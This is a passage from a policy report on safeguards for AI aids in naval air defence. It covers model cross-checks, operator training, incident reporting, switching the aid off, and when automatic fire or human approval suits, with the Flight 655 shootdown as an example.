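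There is technical evidence for independent cross-checks, but no public test of whether they help crews. When Rowe's team altered its ship-tracking data, some of the eight models lost much of their accuracy, while the random forest's accuracy fell only from 100% to 99.7%, even under large changes. This supports the team's proposal to treat disagreement between models as a warning.

However, the starting figure of 100% is suspiciously high and may mean that the team tested the model on tracks from its training data. Military ships were also among the hardest types for the methods to classify. Outside the training data, a cross-check with a separate sensor is probably more useful than one with another program that uses the same sensor.

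### Safeguards that rest mainly on reasoning

Other common safeguards are sensible but largely untested. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and circumstances in which a unit may use an aid, and that operators involved in lethal decisions pass an examination on its limits. Stated limits matter most for learned components, but a limit in a manual is easy to forget during an attack. Software could enforce some limits, for example by warning the crew and then leaving automatic mode when the ship enters waters where nobody has tested the software.

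Crews also need practice without the aid. Babick asks whether losing it in a major battle would create a weakness the ship had not trained for, and notes that watchstanders often work six hours on and six hours off for weeks. Tired crews may welcome the aid but also struggle most when they lose it. A navy could measure this by switching the aid off halfway through an exercise and recording how long crews take to regain their earlier performance.

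Incident reporting can reveal problems that no single crew would recognise. If each of 100 ships has one near miss every two years, the fleet has about 50 a year to study, but most crews would see only one or two in a tour of duty. CSET wants one officer in each unit to be responsible for collecting such reports. The Senate committee's draft would create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

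Neither proposal will work well if sailors expect punishment for reporting an honest mistake. Reports also need to include totals, such as the number of tracks each ship handled, so that investigators can work out how often errors occur. Near misses that nobody noticed will not be reported, so investigators still need to check a sample of ordinary recordings.

Someone must also have clear authority to switch the aid off. The American directive requires clear procedures for this. But a procedure helps only if a person knows when to use it and acts in time, as the delayed cease-fire in the Gettysburg case shows. Turning everything off could leave the ship defenceless, so it is usually safer to switch from automatic fire back to recommendations, which keeps the tracks and rankings available while an officer decides.

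### Automatic defence or human approval?

The case for more automatic defence is strongest when missiles arrive quickly and in large numbers. Ten seconds is too short for a careful review, and several missiles at once can overload one officer. Human approval also failed in some of the known cases, when officers approved the shots at the airliner and the friendly jets. A well-tested system might have made fewer mistakes than a tired crew relaying false altitudes by voice.

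One argument for requiring an officer's approval is that officers sometimes have information the software lacks, such as that friendly jets are due to return or that a ceasefire began an hour ago. An opponent who learns the conditions for automatic fire could try to provoke a shot at something harmless. Errors shared by every ship running the same software are also more dangerous in automatic mode, because no one can undo a shootdown.

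Commanders can combine the two by making most of the decision before the attack. A captain might allow automatic fire for the next 30 minutes, only in one direction, and only against objects flying faster than 250 metres a second and below 100 metres. Flight 655 was flying at less than 200 metres a second and at about 3,700 metres, so either limit would have prevented automatic fire at it, whatever label the crew gave it. A friendly fighter flying low and fast could still meet both conditions, so the captain would also have to keep friendly aircraft out of that area.

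This makes automatic fire reasonable in a declared raid with a clear sky, but requiring approval is the better rule in peacetime near an airway. The hardest case is a single supersonic contact in crowded airspace, where false alarms are common and there is little time to check them. Earlier detection would help more in that case than a faster recommendation. If an aircraft overhead detected the missile at 45 kilometres instead of 25, the officer would have about 40 seconds to review the shot instead of 10.
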